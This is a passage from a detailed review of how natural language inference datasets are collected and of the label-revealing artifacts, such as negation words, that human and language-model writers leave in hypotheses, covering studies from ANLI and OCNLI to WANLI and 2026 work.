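The results support choosing writing over either of these two pairing methods when training a model on a few thousand pairs. The RoBERTa transfer results are fairly consistent, and twice as many judged pairs did not make up for their lower value. "Far superior" is too strong for the NLI tests, where each kind of data did better on test data of its own kind, and for BERT, where the choice made no difference. The results don't show what would happen with hundreds of thousands of pairs.

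### Test data and other ways of forming pairs

Vania and colleagues measured each dataset's quality mainly by training models on it. Such results are only weak evidence of which procedure makes better test data, because a training set can be useful despite artifacts that would spoil a test.

Neither written nor judged data is clearly better on this point. A model trained only on MultiNLI's hypotheses had an advantage on the written tests but not on the judged ones. However, overlap between premise and hypothesis reveals more about the label in the judged tests, and workers agreed less about their labels. Some of that disagreement may reflect real ambiguity, which writers are less likely to produce when they have one label in mind.

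Judging loses much of its price advantage for test data, because written pairs need checking too. At the rates for news, a written pair with four extra labels costs $0.40 + 4 × $0.175 = $1.10, while a judged pair with five labels costs about $0.88. The written pair is only about a quarter more expensive, whereas for training data it costs more than twice as much.

The experiment also tested only two ways of forming pairs, both of which relied on existing sentences. Vania and colleagues doubted that small improvements to these methods would help much. They suggested that a large language model such as GPT-3 could generate pairs from scratch, but warned that it would still need written examples and might introduce biases that are hard to diagnose.

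No later study has repeated Vania and colleagues' comparison with the same text and budget. The nearest is *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), for which GPT-3 generated pairs modeled on MultiNLI examples and paid workers labeled them, revising them where necessary. RoBERTa trained on about 103,000 of these pairs did better on eight outside test sets than RoBERTa trained on all of MultiNLI. On HANS, for example, it scored 89.3% instead of 78.1%. Two workers reviewed each pair for $0.12 apiece, so the labor for one pair cost less than Vania and colleagues had paid for one written hypothesis.

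This result counts against a general claim that people must write the hypotheses, although GPT-3 imitated examples that people had written. The result also depends on the tests, as the earlier comparison did. On MultiNLI's development set, the model trained on the generated pairs scored 80.2%, about 10 points lower than the one trained on MultiNLI.

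## Changing what writers are asked to do

Most of the written datasets discussed so far come from nearly the same task, in which a person reads a premise and writes three hypotheses, one for each label. Their artifacts could therefore come from writing in general or from this particular task. Several later projects kept human writers but changed part of the procedure, such as the premise, the number of hypotheses or the reward.

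### Paragraphs, pre-filled boxes and contrasting premises

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, collected five datasets of 8,500 training examples each, with premises from Wikipedia. They employed 19 professional annotators, about ten of whom worked on each dataset. The baseline version followed MultiNLI's procedure. Each of the other four changed one thing:

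- **Paragraph:** the premise was a whole paragraph.
- **Edit premise:** each box already held a copy of the premise, which annotators could edit or delete.
- **Edit other:** each box held a different Wikipedia sentence that resembled the premise.
- **Contrast:** annotators saw a second, similar premise. They wrote one sentence that was true only of the first premise and one that was false only of the first premise. The researchers found no intuitive way to ask for neutral sentences here, so this version has two labels.

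For each dataset, the table shows the word most strongly associated with a label, measured by PMI, and the accuracy of RoBERTa models trained and tested on that dataset.

| Version | Strongest clue word | PMI | Hypothesis only | Both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | never (contradiction) | 0.94 | 57.9% | 84.8% |
| Paragraph | never (contradiction) | 0.61 | 48.3% | 78.3% |
| Edit premise | years (neutral) | 0.46 | 40.4% | 82.9% |
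| Edit other | refused (contradiction) | 0.57 | 45.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | only (contradiction) | 0.68 | 56.9% | 91.6% |

Guessing would score about 33% on the first four versions and 50% on the last, the contrast version. Editing the premise cut the hypothesis-only model's gain over guessing from about 25 points to 7. Accuracy with both premise and hypothesis fell by only 2 points, so poor labels can't explain the drop. The hypothesis-only gain was about 7 points on the contrast version, compared with 12 on a two-label sample of MultiNLI.

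Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The annotators worked on the versions one after another, and the researchers regularly told them to avoid systematic patterns, such as making entailed hypotheses shorter than contradictions. Many had already received such feedback before the later versions.

Annotators took three to four minutes per prompt in every version, although the researchers had expected paragraphs to slow the work down and pre-filled boxes to speed it up. The contrast version was less productive because each prompt gave two pairs instead of three.

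### Why pre-filled text weakens the negation clue

Writers who start with an empty text box have to think of a false sentence, and negation is an easy way to get one. If they start with a copy of the premise, they can change a single word instead. In one example from the edit-premise data, the premise is about a standpoint that people believe to "promote" Deaf people's right to collective space, and the writer made a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote".

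Copying also spreads the premise's own negations across all three labels. In the earlier example with 100 hypotheses per label, 20 of the 24 hypotheses with "not" were contradictions (83%). Suppose the writers instead edit copies of 100 premises, ten of which contain "not", and leave the word in place. It then appears in 30 hypotheses, ten for each label. If they also add "not" to another ten contradictions, the word appears in 20 contradictions, as before, but these are only 50% of the 40 hypotheses that contain it.

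Both effects probably contributed, although Bowman and colleagues did not measure them separately. Pre-filling a different sentence should also spread any negations it contains across the labels, as long as all three boxes hold the same sentence. However, the writer may have to change more of it to fit the premise.

Editing the premise also weakened a pair artifact, the link between word overlap and label. In the baseline data, an average of about 22% of the words in entailed hypotheses are missing from the premise, compared with 43% in neutral ones. In the edit-premise data, the averages are 17% and 25%. The gap remains in the edit-other data, where the averages are 25% and 48%, although Bowman and colleagues write that neither pre-filled version tends to show a clear link.

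Editing the premise also introduced a weak length clue. Neutral hypotheses average 17.0 words in that version, compared with about 15 for the other labels. In the baseline, the averages for all labels are within half a word of one another. Writers probably make neutral hypotheses longer by adding details, as in SNLI.

### Fewer clues, no better transfer

Bowman and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to find better training data for other tasks. They trained RoBERTa and another language model, XLNet, on each dataset and then further on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The table shows the average scores on those tasks.

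| First trained on | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| No NLI data | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Baseline | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edit premise | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edit other | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrast | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| MultiNLI sample of the same size | 71.0 | 67.6 |

The published averages seem too low. The baseline's eight task scores for RoBERTa average 81.2, but the published average is 72.2, which is their sum divided by nine instead of eight. The other rows show the same pattern, so correcting the averages does not change the order of the versions.

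All five datasets helped, but no variant did better than the baseline. The researchers conclude that the variants made transfer worse, but the evidence for that is weaker. About three quarters or more of the baseline's lead over each variant comes from the three smallest tasks, where a few answers can shift the score by several points. On the five larger tasks, all versions scored nearly the same. The paragraph version was also at a disadvantage because the models could read only 128 word pieces at a time and some paragraphs were longer.

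Bowman and colleagues suggest that an open-ended prompt encourages creativity useful in training data, and that artifacts are "a tolerable side-effect". They did not measure creativity, but editing probably reduces variety, because a writer who changes one word of the premise gives a model few new ways of expressing the same idea.

The way they tested transfer may also matter. A model that has learned to link "never" with contradiction is trained again on each SuperGLUE task, where it can unlearn the link if it doesn't help. Hypothesis clues should do more harm when a model trained on NLI data is tested without further training on examples where the clues are misleading. The results therefore show that removing artifacts doesn't improve this kind of transfer, but they are weaker evidence on whether it would make an NLI model more reliable when used without further training.

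### Three hypotheses per label

Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) tried to get harder examples for OCNLI (Original Chinese Natural Language Inference) by asking writers for more of them. They expected writers who had to produce three hypotheses per label to use up the easy ones first. The hypotheses for the dataset's roughly 56,000 pairs came from 145 university students of Chinese and other languages. Under every condition, the instructions told the students not to let a hypothesis overlap with its premise by more than 70%.

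The table shows the four conditions and the accuracy of two models trained on a machine translation of MultiNLI. Lower scores mean the pairs were harder for those models.

| Condition | Hypotheses per label | Extra instruction | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | None | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Multi | 3 | None | 73.6% | 77.3% |
| Encourage | 3 | Bonus for variety and for contradictions without negation | 68.6% | 71.3% |
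| Constraint | 3 | Negation in only one of the three contradictions | 65.8% | 70.8% |

Asking for more hypotheses lowered the scores a little, and discouraging negation lowered them much more. In the constraint condition, RoBERTa scored 73.5% on the first hypothesis for a label, 70.2% on the second and 68.7% on the third.

Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the later hypotheses and stricter instructions produced more challenging data. But the models were trained on MultiNLI, where negation is a clue to contradiction. Restricting negation takes that clue away, so scores would fall even if the inferences were no harder. The decline from first to third hypothesis could have a similar cause if writers tended to use their one permitted negation in the first contradiction.

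Hu and colleagues report that asking writers for three hypotheses per label, without restricting negation, increased hypothesis-only bias, with negation standing out in the contradictions. A writer who needs nine sentences for one premise may fall back on a formula. However, they give no hypothesis-only accuracy for the separate conditions, and their word counts suggest that the change was small. The word they translate as "no" occurs about 6 times per 100 hypotheses in the single condition and 7 times in the multi condition, and 78% and 79% of those occurrences, respectively, are in contradictions.

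The limit on negation kept negation words out of the three strongest clues in the constraint data, but other words took their place. The two Chinese words for "only" occur in contradictions 83% and 74% of the time, and "at least" occurs in entailments 95% of the time. Writers who are not allowed to negate a statement can still contradict it by restricting it, for example by claiming that only one person came when the premise mentions several.

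Writers may have picked up some of these words from the instructions. In the published version, the sample premise is that John won first prize in his company's swimming competition. The sample contradictions, in English translation, are that he "has not swum before", that he "did not get any prize", and that the company holds only table tennis competitions. "Any" and "only" were later among the strongest clues to contradiction. Nobody tested whether other examples would have led to other clues.

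A hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 65.0% on the test set, 27 points above the majority baseline, even though the set contains only pairs from the encourage and constraint conditions. It did no worse on third hypotheses (65.5%) than on first ones (64.0%), so the wording of later sentences predicted the label just as well, though writers may have needed more thought to produce them.

### Linguists who respond to the data

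A fixed rule against negation leaves writers free to develop other habits. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested whether experts could keep up with such changes by revising the instructions during collection. They divided crowd workers into three groups of similar initial skill. Each group wrote about 3,500 examples in each of five weekly rounds, using premises from the magazine articles in MultiNLI.

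The baseline group followed MultiNLI's procedure throughout. For the other two groups, five linguists examined the data after each round and updated a list of banned words for each label. By the last round, the list for contradictions included "never", "not", "nothing", "only", "always" and "all". The linguists also offered a bonus of 5 to 10 cents for completing optional challenges, such as using none of the premise's content words or relying on background knowledge. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

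The intervention slightly reduced hypothesis artifacts. Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as the training data grew, but less in the two groups with linguists. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and hypothesis-only models still scored above chance on all three datasets. The average link between words and labels is clearer evidence of a reduction, since it strengthened over the rounds in the baseline data and weakened in the other two datasets.

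The pair artifact also shrank. A simple classifier given only the share of the hypothesis's words found in the premise beat the majority baseline by 9.5 points on the baseline data, 8.1 points on data from the group with linguists, and 6.9 points on data from the group with linguists and a chatroom.

When RoBERTa was trained and tested on each group's own data, it scored about 5 points lower on data from the groups with linguists. Parrish and colleagues tested it on examples that four other workers had checked, so they consider label errors an unlikely cause. A model trained only on MultiNLI also did worse on examples from the groups with linguists, so noisy training labels can't fully explain the drop.

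The data may still be more ambiguous as well as harder. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.71 for the baseline group but 0.66 and 0.64 for the other two. As with the Chinese data, a model that has learned MultiNLI's clues will also lose some accuracy on data whose writers were not allowed to use them.

Training on the new data did not improve performance on MultiNLI's mismatched test set or on ANLI, but it did help with some of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on shared words. This improvement appeared in the fourth and fifth rounds, after the linguists had introduced challenges about word overlap, and was statistically significant only for a model already trained on MultiNLI.

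Linguists needed 10 to 12 hours a week for this work, compared with one hour to supervise the baseline group. At $40 an hour for their time, each example cost 31% more than in the baseline, and 58% more with the chatroom. The chatroom made no measurable difference to the data. Workers attempted 21% to 29% of the optional challenges, and more than half of those surveyed said they would have attempted more for higher pay, so a larger bonus might have had a larger effect.

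Experts can also write the hypotheses themselves. For *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021), 27 computer science students wrote most of an Indonesian dataset, and five of the researchers wrote a separate test set covering a range of linguistic phenomena. A hypothesis-only model scored 59.8% on the students' test pairs and 46.0% on the researchers', against majority baselines of 36.7% and 34.9%. The model had trained only on the students' text, so it could have missed clues found only in the experts' writing. But the main negation word was also a weaker clue to the label in the experts' hypotheses, where 62% of its occurrences were in contradictions, compared with 80% in the students'.

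### Rewarding writers for fooling a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used a trained model to discourage writers from leaving clues, instead of having linguists look for them. A writer received a short passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model got the label right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten in the later rounds. Writers earned a bonus when they fooled the model and other people confirmed their label.

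The researchers repeated this over three rounds, each with a stronger model. The test sets contain only confirmed examples that fooled the model. The training sets also include examples it labeled correctly.

This procedure tends to exclude examples with known clues. The first model had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, so it would probably label a contradiction correctly if the word "never" revealed the label, and that example would not enter the test set. The table shows how well this worked, as measured with RoBERTa models. "All data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, the NLI version of FEVER and ANLI. Guessing would score about 33%.

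| Round | Both texts, all data | Hypothesis only, all data | Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 49.7% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 46.3% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 42.8% | 32.2% |

The clues from SNLI and MultiNLI did not help on the new tests, and were slightly misleading in the second round. But a hypothesis-only model that had also trained on ANLI scored 9 to 16 points above chance, so the writers had left other clues. In the second and third rounds, its scores were within 3 points of those of models that read both texts. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains, although they describe the hypothesis-only scores as poor.

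The models given both texts did not necessarily rely on the hypothesis alone. On the third round, Saxon and colleagues later obtained 48.1% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 49.8% from both texts, but the two models were often right about different items. They estimated that both were right on about 27% of the items, close to the 24% expected if their successes were unrelated (0.481 × 0.498). The hypotheses contain usable clues, but the model given both texts evidently made little use of the same ones.

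Some clues are probably habits of individual writers. Nie and colleagues reserved certain workers for the test sets, so the training data contained none of their writing, and found "negligible differences" between these workers' examples and the whole test set. But their figures show a gap that appears only after training on ANLI. Training raised RoBERTa's score from 32.8% to 53.7% on the whole test set, a gain of 21 points, but only from 33.7% to 49.7% on the reserved workers' examples, a gain of 16.

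Whether adversarial writing gives better training data is less clear. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with an equal amount of ANLI, scores on the ANLI development sets rose by 9 to 28 points, while scores on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by half a point or less. Bowman and colleagues found that 8,500 examples drawn from a combined set of 1.1 million ANLI, SNLI and MultiNLI examples transferred slightly worse to SuperGLUE than 8,500 from MultiNLI alone. Only about 15% of the combined sample would have been adversarial, so this comparison is weak evidence about the method.

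The method is also slow. Writers spent an average of 283 seconds per confirmed example that fooled the model. In Bowman and colleagues' baseline version, an annotator produced three pairs in three to four minutes, or one every 60 to 80 seconds, though nobody checked those labels.

### Pairing the sentences after people write them

In all these procedures, the writer still knows which label the hypothesis should have. One part of the Spanish corpus *InferES* avoids this. Twenty-six linguistics students each wrote 20 true and 20 false sentences about the same 20 source sentences. The researchers then left out the source sentences and paired the students' sentences with one another (true with true, false with false, or true with false). Crowd workers who had not written the sentences judged the new pairs.

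Asking students to write "false" sentences can still lead them to use negation. But "false" describes a sentence's relation to the source, while the final label describes its relation to another student's sentence. Re-pairing the sentences is what keeps students from writing to fit the final label. Other people must then label the pairs because the new relations are unknown, but labeling alone would not remove the clue, just as checking SNLI's labels did not.

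The separation is incomplete because two sentences that follow from the same consistent source can't contradict each other, but two false ones can. Imagine 100 true–true pairs, 100 false–false pairs and 100 mixed pairs, with the false sentence as the hypothesis in half of the mixed pairs. Suppose that 40% of the mixed pairs, 15% of the false–false pairs and none of the true–true pairs are contradictions. Then 35 of the 150 pairs with a false hypothesis are contradictions (23%), compared with 20 of the 150 with a true hypothesis (13%). In ordinary elicitation, the figures would be 100% and 0%, apart from errors. A word that students use mainly in false sentences would still be linked to contradiction, but only weakly.

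On the whole corpus, one hypothesis-only model scored 42.3%, 5.5 points above the majority baseline, and another scored 38.8%, 2 points above it. These are small gains for a dataset that people largely wrote. However, the re-paired sentences make up only 1,290 of the 8,055 pairs and have no separate score.

Most of the low result must come from the rest of the corpus, where linguistics students wrote sentences to fit a given label under tighter rules. For each relation, they had to write one affirmative and one negated sentence, so negation could not easily become a sign of contradiction. A program made all the neutral pairs in this part by matching existing sentences at random, for example a premise with a hypothesis written for another premise. A sentence written as a contradiction could therefore reappear in a neutral pair, which weakens any clue in its wording.

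Random matching probably created a pair artifact instead. One of the writers checked 240 of the automatically formed neutral pairs, including 60 whose sentences came from different topics, and found that only 55% had any connection in meaning. A model given both sentences could label many of the other pairs "neutral" just by detecting that the sentences are unrelated.

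## Language models as writers, people as judges

A language model can help make NLI data in two ways. It can write a hypothesis to fit a given label, as SNLI's crowd workers did, or it can produce pairs that people then label. Researchers have tried both, and the label is much easier to predict from the text when the model writes to fit it.

### SNLI's instructions given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2. Each prompt contained one photo caption, SNLI's example about two dogs in a field, and requests for a true, a possibly true and a false alternative caption. To save money, they used only a third of the training captions. The resulting dataset for each model has 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs.

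The researchers then checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand. They agreed with the intended label for 94.3% of GPT-4's pairs, 89.7% of Llama-2's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. They dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77.0% of its labels. Entailment was the hardest label for all four models. The researchers accepted 84% of GPT-4's entailed hypotheses and all of its contradictions.

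The models may have seen SNLI during training, but they did not simply copy it. On average, hypotheses from the three remaining models shared only about a fifth of their words with the SNLI hypothesis for the same caption and label. The researchers also read thousands of examples and concluded that the models had not paraphrased SNLI either.

For the main test, they trained a hypothesis-only BERT on each model's hypotheses and another on SNLI's hypotheses for the same captions. They tested every classifier on all four evaluation sets. Guessing would score about 33%.

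| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Classifiers trained and tested on hypotheses from the same writer scored 86% to 96% for the language models and 72% for people. The scores for the models are about as high as the researchers' agreement with the intended labels, although the researchers had both the caption and the hypothesis and the classifiers had only the hypothesis. The wording of a hypothesis therefore reveals which instruction the model was following, even in some cases where the hypothesis does not fit the caption.

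The classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's text (88%) than on new human text (72%). Proebsting and Poliak suggest that GPT-4's hypotheses contain artifacts similar to SNLI's. A classifier trained on GPT-4's text scored much lower on human text (65%), so GPT-4's hypotheses probably contain only a small part of the range of clues that people leave. Training on them would therefore miss many of SNLI's clues, even though SNLI contains most of GPT-4's.

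They also suggest that the models' texts share patterns, because classifiers trained on one model's text did better on the other models' text than on SNLI. The table supports this only in part. On GPT-4's hypotheses, the classifier trained on human text beat those trained on Llama-2's and Mistral's text, and on Mistral's hypotheses it came within 5 points of them.

### Ten thousand swimming pools

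GPT-4's most common way to contradict a caption was to say that the people in it were swimming. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its training hypotheses, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's data, and 92% of those occurrences are in contradictions. There are about 44,500 hypotheses per label, so roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions must mention swimming. In the matching part of SNLI, the most frequent word that signals contradiction is "sleeping", which occurs in about 3% of contradictions.

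Other clues seem to come from the sample hypotheses in the prompt. In Mistral's data, "There", the first word of the sample entailment, occurs 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments. "Sitting" and "couch", from the sample contradiction, indicate contradiction. In Llama-2's data, "catch", from the neutral sample, indicates a neutral hypothesis. Proebsting and Poliak also count Llama-2's "Someone" as a copied word, but the neutral sample begins with "Some puppies", not "Someone".

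"Couch" is a give-away word for contradiction in SNLI too, though it is only about a fifth as common there as in Mistral's data. This fits Gururangan and colleagues' suspicion that the example had primed the human writers. Nobody has tried a different example with either the human writers or the models. Copying cannot explain the swimming pools, because they aren't in the prompt.

### Why a crowd leaves weaker clues

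Suppose one writer produces 100 hypotheses for each label. She mentions swimming in 30 of her contradictions but in only one hypothesis for each of the other two labels. Of the 32 hypotheses that mention swimming, 30 (94%) are contradictions.

Now suppose that 100 people each write 100 hypotheses per label, and that each person has a different favorite activity, which they mention in 30 of their contradictions and in 1% of their hypotheses under the other two labels. Everyone also mentions each of the other people's favorites in 1% of their hypotheses under every label. Swimming, one person's favorite, then occurs in 30 + 99 = 129 contradictions and in 100 hypotheses under each of the other labels. Contradictions make up 129/329, or 39%, of the hypotheses that mention swimming, which is not much above the third expected by chance. The data still contains a hundred clues, but each is weak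 and appears in only about 1% of contradictions.

As Gardner and colleagues' analysis of SNLI suggested, a crowd dilutes only the habits that differ between its writers.

The number of words a classifier needs is consistent with this explanation. Proebsting and Poliak trained simple classifiers that could use only the ten most informative words in each dataset. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), the extended version of the study, reports that these classifiers scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

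Each prompt also left out the model's earlier answers, so the models, unlike SNLI's workers, could not use them to avoid repetition. A person who had to write 44,500 contradictions without remembering the previous ones might also repeat themselves. The experiment compares three models with a large crowd, so it cannot separate the effect of having few writers from the effect of using machines.

Proebsting and Poliak list further limits. They used only one prompt, and small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers a lot. Unlike the workers, the models could not ask questions about the task. The study also did not test whether the artifacts harm an NLI model trained on both texts. All three models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable.

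### Stereotypes

The 2025 version adds an analysis of stereotypes, using the method that Rudinger and colleagues applied to SNLI. For words such as "man" and "women", Proebsting and Poliak ranked the other words in the same hypothesis by PMI, leaving out any already in the caption.

The models' associations resemble SNLI's. GPT-4 linked "man" with "mowing" and "suit", and "woman" with "baking" and "heels". Mistral linked "men" with "boxing" and "fighting", and "woman" with "baby". But Llama-2 and Mistral both tended to use "scientist" in entailed hypotheses for captions that mention a woman.

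In contradictions, the models sometimes reversed the roles. GPT-4's contradictions of captions about women often mention suits, meetings and business. The researchers think this may also reflect a bias, since it treats a business meeting as an obvious way to make a caption about women false.

They found no clear stereotypes about race or age. For race, this may be because the models mentioned it much less often than SNLI's writers did. The lists show the strongest associations within each dataset, but not whether the models' hypotheses are more or less stereotyped overall than people's.

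### WANLI: a model writes and people decide the label

Even if people had checked GPT-4's SNLI hypotheses, the clue about swimming pools would have remained, because judging weakens a clue only if people relabel many pairs that contain it. This kind of relabeling did happen in WANLI, the dataset that Liu and colleagues built from MultiNLI with GPT-3.

They first trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI, saving a copy after each of five passes through the data. An example was ambiguous if the model's confidence in the correct label varied a lot from copy to copy. The most ambiguous quarter of the examples under each label became the seeds. One seed, labeled entailment, has the premise "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" and the hypothesis "Each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect".

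For each seed, a program found the four examples with the same label whose RoBERTa representations were most similar to the seed's. For the seed about defects, one of these has a premise about six states and a hypothesis about the other 44, and another has a premise about roughly 10 percent of households and a hypothesis about the remaining 90 percent. The topics differ, but in each example the premise describes part of a whole and the hypothesis describes the rest.

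GPT-3 received these five examples with an instruction to write another pair with the same relationship. One result was the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" with the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

A filter then removed pairs that were probably too easy. Each saved copy of RoBERTa gave the new pair a probability for every label, and the researchers calculated

σ = the largest value, over the labels, of SD[p₁(label | pair), …, p₅(label | pair)],

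where SD is the standard deviation and p₁ to p₅ come from the five copies. If the copies gave entailment probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, the standard deviation for that label would be 0.28. If they all gave about 0.95, it would be close to zero. Liu and colleagues kept the half of the pairs with the highest σ, taking equal numbers for each intended label.

Finally, two crowd workers reviewed each pair without seeing the intended label. They could label it as it was, revise it and then label it, or discard it. The pair about the seats became an entailment. Of the 118,724 pairs reviewed, 107,885 remained in the dataset.

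Only 15% of the final pairs are contradictions, although a third of the pairs that passed the filter were meant to be. So probably more than half of the intended contradictions received another label or were removed from the dataset. Liu and colleagues think that GPT-3 imitated contradictions poorly because it was trained mostly on coherent text. This failure was useful in one way, because any phrase that GPT-3 tended to use when imitating contradictions now often occurs under another label.

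Only 3.54% of the final pairs contain a revision. Liu and colleagues had found that when workers could revise freely, they often simplified the examples and brought back the well-known artifacts that writers leave, even though their main task was judging. A revision was therefore kept only when both workers had revised the pair.

### Clues in WANLI's hypotheses and premises

Liu and colleagues used fastText to test how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label, after balancing the labels and cutting MultiNLI to the size of WANLI. The model scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. Chance is 33%, so its margin over chance was about half as large on WANLI.

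But a model given only the premise scored 42.9% on WANLI, whereas the premises in MultiNLI and SNLI contain no information about the label. GPT-3 wrote both the premises and the hypotheses in WANLI, so both could contain clues. The total amount of information about the label in single sentences may therefore not have fallen much.

Some single words still predict a label. "Not" and "no" do so in both MultiNLI and WANLI, while WANLI also has predictive words with no obvious connection to the label, such as "second" and "was". The researchers suspect that differences between the prompts for the three labels introduced these correlations. GPT-3 also changed what the sentences are about. The United States accounts for 46% of the places mentioned in WANLI, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

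An artifact involving both texts in a pair seems weaker in WANLI than in MultiNLI. When a program measured how similar the two texts were in meaning, neutral and contradictory pairs had nearly the same range of scores in WANLI, while the labels were easier to separate by score in MultiNLI.

### Selection or judging

Liu and colleagues made several comparisons that help narrow down why models trained on WANLI did better on the eight outside tests than models trained on MultiNLI. The table shows accuracy in percent on four of the tests and the mean of all eight. HANS, QNLI and BIG-Bench have two labels, and ANLI has three. In QNLI, the hypothesis is a question, which counts as entailed if the premise answers it. BIG-Bench here means four small entailment sets from a larger benchmark.

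| Trained on | Pairs | HANS | QNLI | ANLI | BIG-Bench | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 64.7 | 60.4 |
| MultiNLI, random sample | 103,000 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 29.0 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| MultiNLI, debiased with AFLite | 103,000 | 73.7 | 53.9 | 33.1 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| MultiNLI, most ambiguous | 103,000 | 74.9 | 54.4 | 32.7 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| MultiNLI and Z-Aug | 754,000 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 33.4 | 66.1 | 61.3 |
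| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 68.4 | 36.8 | 70.8 | 65.5 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 81.4 | 41.1 | 85.2 | 71.4 |

Choosing the most ambiguous MultiNLI examples instead of random ones raised the mean by about 3 points, and AFLite, an algorithm that filters out biased examples, raised it by 2. WANLI raised it by 13. Selecting among human-written examples therefore explains only a small part of the gain. (Liu and colleagues' table of MultiNLI subsets gives WANLI lower scores, including 75.4 instead of 85.2 on BIG-Bench, but its mean is still 69.4.)

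The rest could come from the new text, from the filter that picked the ambiguous half of it, or from the people who judged it. Z-Aug offers a rough comparison, because a model also generated its pairs and a program filtered them for known artifacts, but nobody judged them. Adding Z-Aug to MultiNLI raised the mean by about 1 point, while adding WANLI, which is less than a third as large, raised it by 5. This is consistent with a benefit from judging, but the two datasets were also made with different generators and filters.

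GPT-3 failed to write a contradiction so often that human judging was clearly needed to get correct labels. Workers were also told to label a statement followed by a question as entailment if the statement answers the question. QNLI uses the same rule, and WANLI's largest gain over MultiNLI, almost 29 points, was on QNLI. Part of that gain may come from this shared convention rather than from better inference.

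Liu and colleagues did not test versions of WANLI that each left out one step, because every version would have required another large dataset with human labels. It is therefore unknown how much judging and filtering the new text each contributed. The filter kept pairs that were ambiguous for RoBERTa, which could have tailored the data to that model. But T5, which was not used to make the dataset, also did better on all eight tests when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI.

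### Newer models and instructions to avoid clues

Nobody has repeated the SNLI test with current models. In the nearest experiment, a small one, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*) had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for Wikipedia sentences published after 1 September 2026. The models wrote one set using MultiNLI's instructions, with some of its training pairs as examples, and another using instructions that ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions.

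Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs without seeing the intended label and agreed with it 85.6% of the time. The researchers kept only the pairs to which the volunteers gave the intended label, 168 in MultiNLI's style and 148 in the style meant to avoid clues.

A simple hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the new pairs in MultiNLI's style, 54.3% on MultiNLI itself, and 41.9% on the new pairs written to avoid clues. Negation words occur in 39% of the contradictions in the new MultiNLI-style pairs and in none of the contradictions in the pairs written to avoid clues.

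A classifier trained on human text was more accurate on the models' text than on people's, as with GPT-4 and SNLI. The samples are small, but the standard error of the 65.5% is under 4 points, so an 11-point difference is unlikely to be chance. It is less clear that the models share people's habits, because they had MultiNLI examples to imitate. The 41.9% is encouraging, but the classifier could recognize only clues that also occur in MultiNLI. Other clues could have replaced those, as other words replaced negation when Hu and colleagues limited it in their Chinese dataset, and 148 pairs are too few to train a classifier that could find them.

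Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether language models use these clues. They removed all nouns from the new pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each of eight models kept. All eight kept more on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the others. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, kept 72% on the former and 47% on the latter (accuracies of about 81% and 63%). When they instead removed everything except nouns and verbs, including words such as "not", all seven models they tested kept more on the other pairs.

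The models evidently can use the clues but don't need them to score well. On the complete texts, every model scored at least 93% in both styles. The hypotheses written to avoid clues were also longer, so clues are not the only difference between the two groups.

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, combined such instructions with filtering. They had GPT-5.2 write premises and hypotheses about Southeast Asian culture. In a pilot with 2,400 pairs, some frequent words were associated with particular labels, so the researchers banned those words. They also required the three hypotheses for each premise to differ by at most four words in length, and did not allow contradictions that simply negated the premise.

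Some of the rules applied to only one or two labels, which can create new clues. For instance, neutral and contradictory hypotheses could not contain "all" or "only", so those words would become signs of entailment if entailed hypotheses still contained them. The length rule avoided this problem because it applied to all labels alike.

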